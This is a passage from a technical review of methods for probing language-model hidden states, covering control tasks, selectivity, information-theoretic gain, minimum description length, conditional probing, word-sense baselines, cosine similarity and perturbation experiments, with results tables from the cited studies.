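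A more serious problem concerns what control accuracy measures. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn arbitrary labels, because no language model's hidden states contain them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a version with random weights. They used a linear probe, a neural probe, and a method without a separate classifier. For the last, they gave GPT-2 the sentence and the word, trained a series of vectors to put in front of them, and read the tag from the model's next prediction.

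| Method | GPT-2, tags | GPT-2, control | Random weights, tags | Random weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Neural probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy measures how well a probe can identify words from a particular set of hidden states, so it depends on those states as well as on the probe. From one network to the other, it fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the neural probe and 67 for prompting. In ELMo, the control accuracy of one linear probe design ranged from 65.2% to 75.7% depending on the layer. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same hidden states. When it differs between layers or models, researchers should check whether the linguistic score or the control score is responsible.

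The two kinds of control rank the methods in opposite orders. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it also extracts the least from the random network, where it barely beats the 12.6% for always giving the most common tag. Li and colleagues took the second result as the better guide, but their random network was a weak baseline. Even the neural probe reached only 47.9% on it, whereas a list of each word's most frequent tag scored about 90% on Zhang and Bowman's newspaper text. The probes evidently failed to identify most words from the random hidden states, perhaps because they saw the training data only once.

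### Why the hidden state cannot add information

Pimentel and colleagues also questioned the distinction between what a probe learns and what a representation holds. Their argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let T be the tag of a word and R its hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing anything, and H(T | R) is what remains for an ideal observer who sees the hidden state. The difference is the mutual information:

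I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can measure H(T | R) directly. A probe gives an estimate that is too high, because its average loss is

loss = H(T | R) + KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) minus the loss never overestimates the information. The best estimate therefore comes from the probe with the lowest loss, whatever its size. On this view, there is no reason to prefer simple probes, and no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the answer.

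But the same reasoning leads to an awkward conclusion. Let S be the sentence and R now the full set of hidden states that a model such as BERT computes from it:

1. BERT computes R from S alone. Processing a variable cannot add information about anything else, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, it is possible in principle to recover S from R. By the same rule, I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
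3. Both can hold only if I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The hidden states contain exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would show how predictable tags are from English sentences but nothing about BERT. The assumption in step 2 is mild, and later proofs support it for left-to-right transformers.

### The gain over fastText

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions. A control function c removes something from the representation while the labels stay real. Theirs identifies the word behind a hidden state and substitutes a static embedding of it, such as its fastText vector. The gain is the information lost in the exchange:

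gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In practice, the researcher trains one probe on fastText and another on BERT and subtracts their losses. Pimentel and colleagues did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 neural probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Four of the languages show the range of results, in bits of remaining uncertainty:

| Language | Tags: fastText | Tags: BERT | Gain | Dependency labels: fastText | Dependency labels: BERT | Gain |
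|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Czech | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

(The Czech gain differs from the two losses because of rounding.)

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages on part-of-speech tags, but in all eleven on dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object". Pimentel and colleagues expressed each gain as a share of the total uncertainty. For English, the gain was 4.4% on tags and 12.2% on dependency labels, the largest gain for any language on that task. They concluded that BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline.

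Those percentages understate how useful context is. The uncertainty about an English tag is 3.61 bits before any input, and fastText removes all but 0.39. BERT removes 41% of what remains, and 55% of the corresponding remainder for dependency labels. Because fastText already removes most of the uncertainty in tagging, dividing by the total makes the contribution of context look small.

The theory rules out negative gains, so the measured ones cannot be real amounts of information. They occur because a probe trained on limited data fits fastText vectors more easily than BERT's hidden states. The experiment therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract, which the theory leaves out. Pimentel and colleagues recognised this and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but did not offer one.

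### Are selectivity and gain the same criterion?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction using the same equations. They rewrote the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A probe's loss can be low because the representation is rich in information (high mutual information) or because the probe has learned the task well (small KL divergence). KL divergence can only raise the loss, so a good probe never makes a representation look richer than it is. This supports some claims about a single representation, but most probing studies compare representations, and if two contain equal information, the one that is easier to fit will have the lower loss.

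Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity, measured in loss, with gain. Each differs from the true mutual information or gain by an error of the same form, apart from constants:

error = KL on the real task − KL on the control

Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent criteria, and Belinkov repeats this in his review, but the measurements give the claim little support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz considered this high because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, the best probe by one criterion will often rank poorly on the other.

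The derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states. This is not true of Hewitt and Liang's task, where a linear probe recovered 71% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer. A firmer, practical result is that both criteria favoured a small penalty on large weights, and results on both got worse when training stopped too early.

### Description length and the online code

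*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed using description length to measure ease of extraction. Description length is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. It reflects both how good the probe is at the end of training and how much effort it took to get that good, while accuracy reflects only the first.

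If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit and one with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15. The receiver also needs the probe, and the online code provides it without sending any weights:

1. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver each train the same probe on that block, from the same starting weights.
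3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until all labels have arrived.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Take an invented example with 800 nouns to label as singular or plural. The two representations lead to equally good probes in the end, but one needs fewer examples:

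| Block | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns 1–100, no probe | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Nouns 101–200 | 30 bits | 90 bits |
| Nouns 201–400 | 40 bits | 120 bits |
| Nouns 401–800 | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Total | 210 bits | 350 bits |

By the last block, both probes need 0.1 bits per noun, so a test after full training would probably show a tie, even though the code for B is two thirds longer. Zhang and Bowman had found a similar effect by cutting the probe's training data to 1%. The length of the online code summarizes the probe's performance across the whole range of data sizes in one number. Voita and Titov used eleven sizes, from 0.1% to 100%.

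They applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the labels without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, tags | Accuracy, control | Online code, tags | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

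At the input layer, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to encode. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe designs at this layer, while code length never did. Code length also ranks ELMo's layers consistently across random seeds. Layer 1 had the shorter code with all five seeds, whereas accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2 with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

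Voita and Titov checked these results with a variational code, which counts the probe's weights toward the total code length and removes units that do not shorten it. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the original 1,000 units in each hidden layer, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The real tags follow a simpler rule, and Voita and Titov found this without choosing a probe size by hand.

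Description length offers less of an advantage over accuracy when the baseline is an untrained network. On dependency labels, ELMo's trained first layer cut the online code from 175 kilobits at the input to 74. An untrained layer cut it to 106, achieving 68% of that reduction. It also achieved 72% of the trained layer's improvement in accuracy, so the two measures nearly agree. Voita and Titov reported that context helped the untrained network no more than half as much as the trained one. They calculated this by dividing the length of the plain code by the length of the probe's code, a ratio that magnifies differences between short codes.

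Code length still depends on the family of probes. It also grows with the size of the dataset, so raw lengths from different datasets are not comparable. Researchers continue to use the online code, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

### Conditional probing

With control functions and most static-embedding baselines, researchers train two separate probes and subtract one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Conditional probing* that this method can hide the information they are looking for.

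Suppose a test set has 1,000 words to label as nouns or verbs. Of these, 900 have only one possible tag, 540 of them nouns and 360 verbs. The other 100 are ambiguous words like "run", half used as nouns and half as verbs. The hidden state contains a single feature, which gives the correct tag for ambiguous words and is blank for all others.

| Input to the probe | Unambiguous words correct | Ambiguous words correct | Accuracy |
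|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | 900 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 95% |
| Hidden state | 540 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 64% |
| Both | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The hidden state resolves every case that the word list cannot, but a probe on the hidden state alone has to guess "noun" whenever the feature is blank. Subtracting the separate scores therefore gives 64 − 95 = −31 points, which makes the hidden state look far worse than the word list. When both probes receive the word form, the difference is 100 − 95 = +5 points, the most that any hidden state could add.

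This is conditional probing. With B for the baseline vector and R for the hidden state, the researcher computes

score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0]

The brackets join two vectors end to end to form the probe's input. In the second probe, zeros replace the hidden state. Both probes receive the baseline, so the comparison does not penalize the hidden state for lacking information that the baseline already provides.

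Pimentel and colleagues proved that their gain equals conditional information, which is true for perfect probes. A perfect probe can recover the word from any hidden state, so the hidden state always includes the baseline's information. Real probes often cannot recover the word, as ELMo's falling control accuracies show, and subtracting the baseline's information then gives a different result from conditioning on the baseline.

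Hewitt and colleagues based the method on usable information, also called V-information, where V is the set of probes that the researcher allows. Remaining uncertainty becomes the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach:

H_V(T | R) = the minimum over all f in V of the average of −log f(T | R)

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V, the set of allowed probes, contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, and the hidden state cannot add to what the sentence already contains. If V contains only linear probes, a network can increase usable information by rearranging its input. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Decrypting the document makes that information usable without adding any. This resolves Pimentel's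 paradox but makes every result relative to V. The claim "layer 5 encodes number" becomes "a linear probe can predict number from layer 5", which is narrower but can be tested with a probe.

The method also settles much of the dispute about ELMo's layers. These are the results in bits, with ELMo's input layer as the baseline:

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditioning: layer 1 | Conditioning: layer 2 |
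|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Layer 1 still leads layer 2 on parts of speech, but by 0.02 bits instead of 0.04. Hewitt and Liang were right to suspect that easier access to word identity favoured layer 1. That access explains about half of the difference on this measure, but accounting for it does not put layer 2 ahead, whereas selectivity did. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditioning showed that only the information already available at the input fades, while the information that comes from context stays usable much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

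An untrained layer would probably also get a positive conditional score, because it too mixes in neighbouring words. A positive score therefore does not show that training produced the information. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher could use the untrained network's hidden states as the baseline vector B.

### Control tasks in recent studies

Control tasks remain in regular use. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for part-of-speech tagging in six languages and probed seven models with a small neural probe of 50 hidden units. The table gives each model's best selectivity across its layers, for three of the models and four of the languages:

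| Model | Swahili | Igbo | Luganda | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, trained on 100 languages | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 38.2 |
| AfroXLMR-large, XLM-R adapted to African languages | 21.8 | 7.6 | 27.0 | 42.5 |
| AfroLM, trained from scratch on 23 African languages | 23.6 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 38.9 |

The adapted model beats the original in all four languages, including Luganda. Luganda was in neither model's training data, although related Bantu languages were. Aduah and Meyer conclude that adaptation improves what the hidden states encode. The comparison is reasonable because both models have the same architecture and the probes use the same words and labels.

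Comparing selectivity across languages is riskier. isiXhosa packs many grammatical elements into single words, so a test set probably contains many forms that the probe has never seen. The probe can only guess the random tags of these forms, which lowers the control score and raises selectivity whatever the model has learned. A selectivity of 42.5 for isiXhosa and 7.6 for Igbo therefore does not mean that the model represents isiXhosa grammar five times as well as Igbo grammar.

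AfroLM has the highest selectivity in four of the six languages, and Aduah and Meyer suggest that its method of choosing training examples may have helped. Its selectivity could also be high because words are harder to identify from its hidden states, as in ELMo's second layer. On named entities, where Aduah and Meyer subtracted the score of an untrained copy of each model, AfroLM had the smallest gain of the seven models in Swahili, Luganda and Naija Pidgin. Reporting the linguistic and control accuracies alongside selectivity would help decide between the two explanations.

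Aduah and Meyer used untrained networks for named entities because a name can span several words, and it is unclear how to assign random labels to such spans. They did the same for news topics, since the method of giving each word a random label does not extend to whole articles. Belinkov had already noted this limitation for sentence-level properties.

Selectivity also has more than one definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and doesn't mention word types. If each token were given its own random label, the control task would amount to shuffling the labels, and selectivity would measure only how far the probe beats chance.

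The same issue affects *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026), which probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive people find them. The control shuffled the ratings among the words. Each word had a single vector, and the test words never appeared in the probe's training data, so memorising the training ratings could not help on the test. The control R² scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, all worse than predicting the average rating for every word.

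Selectivity is the R² on the real ratings minus the R² on the shuffled ones, so a negative R² on the shuffled ratings raises it. In a hypothetical example, one layer has an R² of 0.50 on the real ratings and −0.20 on the shuffled ones, for a selectivity of 0.70. Another has 0.52 and −0.05, for a selectivity of 0.57. The first layer has the higher selectivity only because its probe did worse on the shuffled ratings. This may be why the two measures disagree about bidirectional models, where the best layer was in the last fifth in 7% of cases by selectivity and in 30% by plain R². Both measures support Tikhomirova and Wulff's broader conclusion that the last layers are usually not the best source of word meaning.

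A good control randomises whatever a probe could exploit without reading the property itself, which may be something other than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so that position predicts the label as well as before but differences between states at the same position no longer do. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

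The subtraction can also apply to measures other than probe scores. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for twelve properties at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to changes along the directions each probe used, and subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. In the larger model, 59% of the differences were positive during the first 32 training steps, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 90% were positive from step 64 onward. The first clear peak in these differences generally came at or before the steepest rise in selectivity, which suggests that the training loss becomes sensitive to these directions before the property becomes much easier for a probe to read.

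## Baselines for inflection and word sense

Hewitt and Liang's random labels measure how well a probe can memorise words. For inflection and word sense, a probe can often predict the real labels just by memorising words. "Walked" is nearly always a past form, and "pitcher" in Wikipedia nearly always means a baseball player. A study of inflection therefore needs a baseline that uses only the word form, and a study of word sense needs one that uses only how common each sense is.

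### What the word form gives away

A word-form baseline that lists each word's usual tag fails on new words. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) used a stronger baseline, an LSTM that reads the sentence letter by letter and learns only from the probe's labelled examples. The LSTM can label unfamiliar verbs using endings such as "-ed", which a language model can't read directly from token numbers. They compared it with two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting the tense of English verbs. Both models outperformed the LSTM, so pretraining contributed something beyond spelling and the labelled examples.

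Acs and colleagues found that masking the target word hurt performance more than masking other parts of the sentence, which suggests that most of the information still came from the word itself. They also kept ambiguous forms, such as "read" in "I read your letter", which some earlier datasets left out. Without such forms, a complete word list could in principle solve the whole task.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied Hewitt and Liang's kind of control task to 25 models in six languages. The models range from BERT to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families of 2024. At every layer, Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a small neural one to predict two properties of a word. One was its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The other was its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form, so that "walk" and "walked" share a label. These are the approximate results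 for English:

| Property | Accuracy of linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly all layers | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lexeme | 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, then falling | close to 0 |

Judged by accuracy alone, early layers would seem to represent both properties well. Li and Subramani conclude from the low selectivity that the high lexeme scores come mostly from surface correlations. They may be right, but low selectivity is hard to avoid on this task. "Walked" always belongs to "walk", so a probe can solve the lexeme task as it solves the control task, by memorising a label for each word form. Selectivity could therefore be low even for a model that grouped "walk" and "walked" perfectly. A better test would be to train the probe on "walk" and "walks" and test it on "walked", for which it has no memorised label.

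The inflection result is more informative. Thousands of words share a few inflection labels, and in all six languages the probes learned this shared pattern much more easily than they memorised arbitrary labels. This does not show that context contributes, however, because static embeddings that place plural nouns together could pass the same control. Context is needed to distinguish functions that share a form, such as the English infinitive and present tense, but Li and Subramani did not examine those cases separately.

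They also probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at several points during pretraining. Inflection accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly, while selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of this change.

Li and Subramani also added the difference between two class averages to a hidden state, for example to move "jumped" towards the "-ing" forms. The linear probe's prediction usually changed as intended, but they acknowledge that they did not measure changes in the model's output. The result is weak evidence about the model, since a linear probe trained to separate two classes will tend to respond to the difference between their averages.

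### The most-frequent-sense baseline

Word sense disambiguation means choosing a word's meaning in a sentence from a fixed list. The most-frequent-sense baseline always chooses the word's most common sense in the training data, regardless of the sentence. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) reports this baseline for each of the 20 nouns in its dataset, CoarseWSD-20. The dataset contains Wikipedia sentences in which the noun is a link, and the page it links to is taken as its sense.

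"Yard" has two senses in the dataset, the unit of length and the spar that holds a sail. The training set has 121 sentences with the unit sense and 23 with the spar sense, and the test set has 61 and 11. The baseline always predicts "unit of length" and gets 61 of 72 right, or 84.7%.

Loureiro and colleagues tested BERT by averaging its hidden states for "yard" over the training sentences for each sense, then giving each test sentence the sense whose average was closest. They also trained a linear classifier without a language model, using the average of each sentence's fastText vectors.

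| Method | Units correct | Spars correct | Accuracy | Average over the two senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 61 of 61 | 0 of 11 | 84.7% | 50.0% |
| fastText classifier | 61 of 61 | 7 of 11 | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| BERT-base, closest sense | 44 of 61 | 11 of 11 | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| BERT-large, closest sense | 53 of 61 | 11 of 11 | 88.9% | 93.4% |

The last column averages the share of units and the share of spars that each method got right. Loureiro and colleagues label these scores macro-F1, but the published values for fastText and BERT match this simpler average, and the counts in the table follow from that average.

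BERT-base has lower accuracy than a method that ignores the sentence, although it correctly identifies every use that means a spar. All its errors are on the common sense, because it chooses the sense with the closest average, regardless of how common that sense is. BERT-base scores higher than the other method when scores are averaged over the senses. Accuracy is of little use for words with one dominant sense, since always answering "baseball player" for "pitcher" is right 99.5% of the time.

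Across all 20 nouns, average accuracy is 66.5% for the most-frequent-sense baseline, 93.8% for the fastText classifier and 94.0% for BERT-base. By this measure, BERT-base is barely better than the static vectors of the words in the sentence. When each sense counts equally, however, BERT-base scores 94.5% and fastText 84.9%.

Both comparisons are slightly unfair, because the fastText classifier learns how common each sense is and the BERT method does not. Loureiro and colleagues also trained both on sets in which every sense was equally common, and BERT-base then led by about 5 points on both measures. This lead is probably a better estimate of what BERT's hidden states add, although balancing the senses required discarding training sentences, which may have hurt the classifier more than the BERT method.

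### Correcting cosine similarity

Many studies of word meaning compare hidden states directly by cosine similarity instead of training a probe. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used it to measure how much a word's hidden state changes from sentence to sentence.

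Suppose the hidden states of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. Context would seem to change them very little. But if random words in the same layer have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" are less alike than two unrelated words, and context must change the vectors considerably. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words:

corrected similarity = average cosine between occurrences of the word − average cosine between random words

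In the example, this gives 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04. The example is plausible, since the average cosine between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

After the correction, occurrences of the same word became less similar in the higher layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. This shows that context affects those layers more, but not that they separate word senses. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" varied more than almost any others, though they do not have distinct senses as "bank" does.

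Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high similarity of random words to a few dimensions. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A dimension with very large values can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, although their second values have opposite signs. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. In BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension changed the similarities between words so much that the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

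These dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero in the last layer hardly changed the model's predictions. So a raw cosine can depend mostly on values that have little effect on the model's output.

Ethayarajh's correction does not solve this problem. It lowers every similarity in a layer by the same amount, so the most similar pair stays the most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension before computing the cosine:

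z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the dimension's average over many words and σ is its standard deviation. With this change, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers, and the last layers did at least as well as the middle ones. The apparent loss of word meaning in the last layers was therefore largely a product of the measure. This does not explain away Tikhomirova and Wulff's similar result, because trained probes can learn to give such dimensions little weight.

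Extreme values also occur in newer models. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

### Perturbing a model with one example

Like probes, cosines do not test whether hidden states affect what the model does. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, take a different approach. They fine-tune the model on one altered example and measure which of its other predictions change. If the model represents two examples in a similar way, a change to one should carry over to the other. The procedure for the word "duck" is:

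1. Mask "duck" in the sentence "A duck quacks".
2. Fine-tune all the model's weights for one to five steps, so that an arbitrary word, "glam", becomes more likely in the gap and "duck" less likely.
3. Measure how far the odds have moved from "duck" to "glam" in other sentences that contain "duck".
4. Start again from the original model with the next sentence.

Step 2 minimises the loss

loss = log p(duck | A ___ quacks) − log p(glam | A ___ quacks)

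Step 3 uses the same log odds-ratio that Arora and colleagues use for their interventions. In an invented example, fine-tuning lowers the probability of "duck" in "The duck led her ducklings" from 0.60 to 0.30 and raises the probability of "glam" from 0.0001 to 0.01. The effect is log(100 × 2) ≈ 5.3. In "She had to duck", the probability of "duck" stays at 0.40 and the probability of "glam" only doubles, so the effect is log 2 ≈ 0.7. The change has carried over mainly to the other sentence about the bird.

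Rozner and Shain summarise the effects across all pairs with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair from the same class shows a larger effect than a random pair from different classes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Two uses of "-er"

English uses "-er" to form nouns from verbs, as in "teacher", and to form comparatives, as in "taller". Rozner and Shain collected one sentence for each of 98 such words. They perturbed the model to favour a word's form without the suffix, for example by making "tall" more likely than "taller" in "The man was taller than the boy". Then they measured whether the other words also shifted towards their forms without "-er".

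The baseline was the cosine between the hidden states of the "-er" words, computed both in the last layer and in whichever layer gave the highest AUC on the test sentences. GPT-BERT is a model trained on about as much text as a child might encounter.

| Model | Perturbation, trained | Perturbation, untrained | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.868 |
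| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.893 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.529 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 | 0.722 | 0.883 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.537 | 0.727 | 0.908 |

The gap between 0.889 and 0.518 in RoBERTa-large is strong evidence that training produced the distinction. Rozner and Shain make the stronger claim that perturbation does not find representations in untrained models. That conclusion depends partly on the choice of suffix. Many of the words split into several tokens and share the last one, such as "er". In the untrained RoBERTa-large, changes carried over strongly between words with the same last token, with an average effect of 2.6 within a class and 3.3 between classes, compared with about −0.1 for words without a shared token.

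The untrained model's AUC stayed near chance because both classes end in "-er". If the experiment had compared "-er" with "-ing", mainly words in the same class would have shared a last token, and the untrained model could have scored well above 0.5. This method therefore still needs an untrained model as a baseline. In the trained model, the effect between classes was only 0.04 even for words with the same last token, so training had largely removed the influence of shared spelling.

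Rozner and Shain also repeated the experiment without the rest of the sentence. Among single-token words, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.995. The main result therefore doesn't require context for these words, because the model has learned which are comparatives and which are nouns. In another version, they trained the model to predict "blue" in every gap, without mentioning the original word. The AUC was 0.743, so the sentences carry some information about the class of the missing word.

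### Word senses under perturbation

For word senses, Rozner and Shain used the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20 and replaced each with "glam". They sampled up to 100 sentences per noun, divided as evenly as possible among its senses. The most-frequent-sense baseline has no advantage, because a method that treats all sentences alike gets an AUC of 0.5. The word form doesn't help, because every sentence in a comparison contains the same noun.

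| Model | Perturbation, trained | Perturbation, untrained | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.759 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.816 | 0.889 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

Perturbation beats the best cosine layer in three of the five models. The choice of "glam" made little difference, since three other replacements gave scores between 0.865 and 0.889 in ModernBERT-large. The effects also reflect how related the senses are. For "square", changes carried over more between the shape and the town square than from either to the company Square.

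The scores do not show how much of this depends on more than the topic of the sentence. Sentences about Apple the company tend to share words such as "computer", and the fastText classifier identified senses well from such words. The untrained model is not a suitable baseline for topic, because it has not learned that "computer" and "software" are related. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) uses a more suitable baseline, which averages the static Word2Vec vectors of all the words in each sentence and compares the averages by cosine. An AUC for this baseline would show how much of the 0.871 requires a language model.

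### A baseline chosen with hindsight

Rozner and Shain deliberately gave cosine an advantage by choosing its best layer on the test sentences themselves. Cosine therefore got the highest score that any layer could achieve, so a poor choice of layer can't explain the cases where perturbation still scores higher. Earlier work had found that the middle layers often distinguish word senses best, so a comparison with only the last layer could have made perturbation look better than it is. In RoBERTa-large, the "-er" results would have been 0.889 for perturbation and 0.657 for cosine.

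Results where perturbation loses to cosine are harder to interpret. In RoBERTa-large, cosine leads by only 0.004 on "-er", and choosing its layer in hindsight could easily account for that. Hindsight is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.171 in GPT-BERT. Perturbation also benefited somewhat from labelled data, because Rozner and Shain chose its learning rate and number of steps by AUC on separate training sentences. Choosing the cosine layer on those same sentences would make the comparison more even.

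Although cosine was given an advantage, Rozner and Shain did not standardise the hidden states before computing it, so a few dimensions may have dominated the result. Standardising might raise the last-layer scores in particular, and possibly the best-layer scores too.

Much of perturbation's deficit on "-er" comes from words that split into several tokens:

| Model | One token: perturbation | One token: best cosine | Several tokens: perturbation | Several tokens: best cosine |
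|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.796 | 0.917 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.940 | 0.971 | 0.788 | 0.931 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.723 | 0.914 |

On single-token words, perturbation outperforms cosine in four of the five models, all except ModernBERT-base. On words with more than one token, it always does worse. Rozner and Shain suspect a technical cause, since replacing "merrier" with "merry" often means replacing several tokens with one. The methods' input also differs, because cosine uses the hidden state of the visible word, such as "taller", while perturbation masks the word. Cosine can therefore succeed on "-er" from the word form alone, and there are no cosine scores for untrained models to show how much the form contributes.

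### Evidence from a method with a lower score

A causal method can have a lower AUC than cosine similarity and still add evidence. A high perturbation AUC shows that a change learned from one example alters the model's predictions for others of the same class, whereas a high cosine AUC shows only that hidden states differ between the classes, which could be true even if the difference had no effect on the output. For the claim about predictions, the most important comparisons are with chance and with models that lack the distinction. Trained models score clearly higher than untrained ones in both experiments.

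The evidence is causal only in a limited sense. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the result does not show where the distinction is stored or whether the unmodified model uses it when predicting a word. Two examples could also influence each other because their contexts contain similar words.

An earlier method had this last problem. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, briefly trained LSTMs on sentences with one structure, such as a type of relative clause, and then measured how much more predictable other sentences became. Predictability increased more for sentences with the same structure, which they took as evidence that the models represent syntax.

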